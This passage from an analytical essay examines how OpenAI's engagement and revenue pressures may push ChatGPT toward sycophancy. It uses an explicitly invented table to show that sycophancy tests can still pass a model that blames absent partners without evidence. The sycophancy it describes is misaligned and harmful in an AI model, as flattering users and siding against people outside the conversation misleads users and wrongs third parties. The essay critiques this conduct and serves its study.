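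The argument is weaker for people who use ChatGPT for free, because OpenAI has to keep them coming back if it wants them to subscribe later. Even a subscription aligns OpenAI's interests only with those of the customer. The woman might happily keep paying for a chatbot that always takes her side. Her partner's interests would affect OpenAI's income only if she came to regret the advice or he stopped using ChatGPT because of it.

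Critics focus more on the company's need to grow. The Decoder argues that OpenAI needs extraordinary revenue growth to justify a valuation of about $500 billion. It also cites a leaked January 2025 strategy paper that described ChatGPT as a "super assistant" competing with human interaction. That description seems hard to reconcile with a rule about respecting users' ties to other people. But the paper shows what OpenAI hoped to sell, which doesn't prove that anyone trained ChatGPT to draw people away from their friends.

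The best evidence about the company's incentives comes from October 2025. OpenAI released its update for people in distress on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

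OpenAI could meet a target for daily users without a flattering model, for example by offering faster answers or better image tools. But Turley connected the problem to the model that validated people less, and one obvious fix is to make the model more pleasing. Daily use was also one of the measures that had favoured HH in April.

OpenAI now has better defences against a repeat. It measures sycophancy, and it released GPT-5 even though the model was less validating than GPT-4o. But if a company still prefers whichever version people return to most often, its tests will rule out only the faults they measure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it tests three versions and rejects any with a sycophancy score above 0.06.

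| Version | Increase in daily users | Sycophancy score | Quarrels in which it blames the absent person without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.04 | 10% |
| B | 3% | 0.05 | 25% |
| C | 5% | 0.14 | 30% |

In April 2025, when it had no sycophancy test, the company would probably have chosen C. It would now reject C, but it would choose B over A because the overall score barely reflects how the model treats people outside the conversation. It would choose A only if it also measured the last column and accepted a smaller increase in daily users.

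The pressure therefore doesn't seem to have weakened. OpenAI has added more checks on its models, which probably make another update as flattering as HH less likely. The checks offer less protection against a model that is pleasant and restrained in its praise but still too readily gives the worst interpretation of a husband's behavior.
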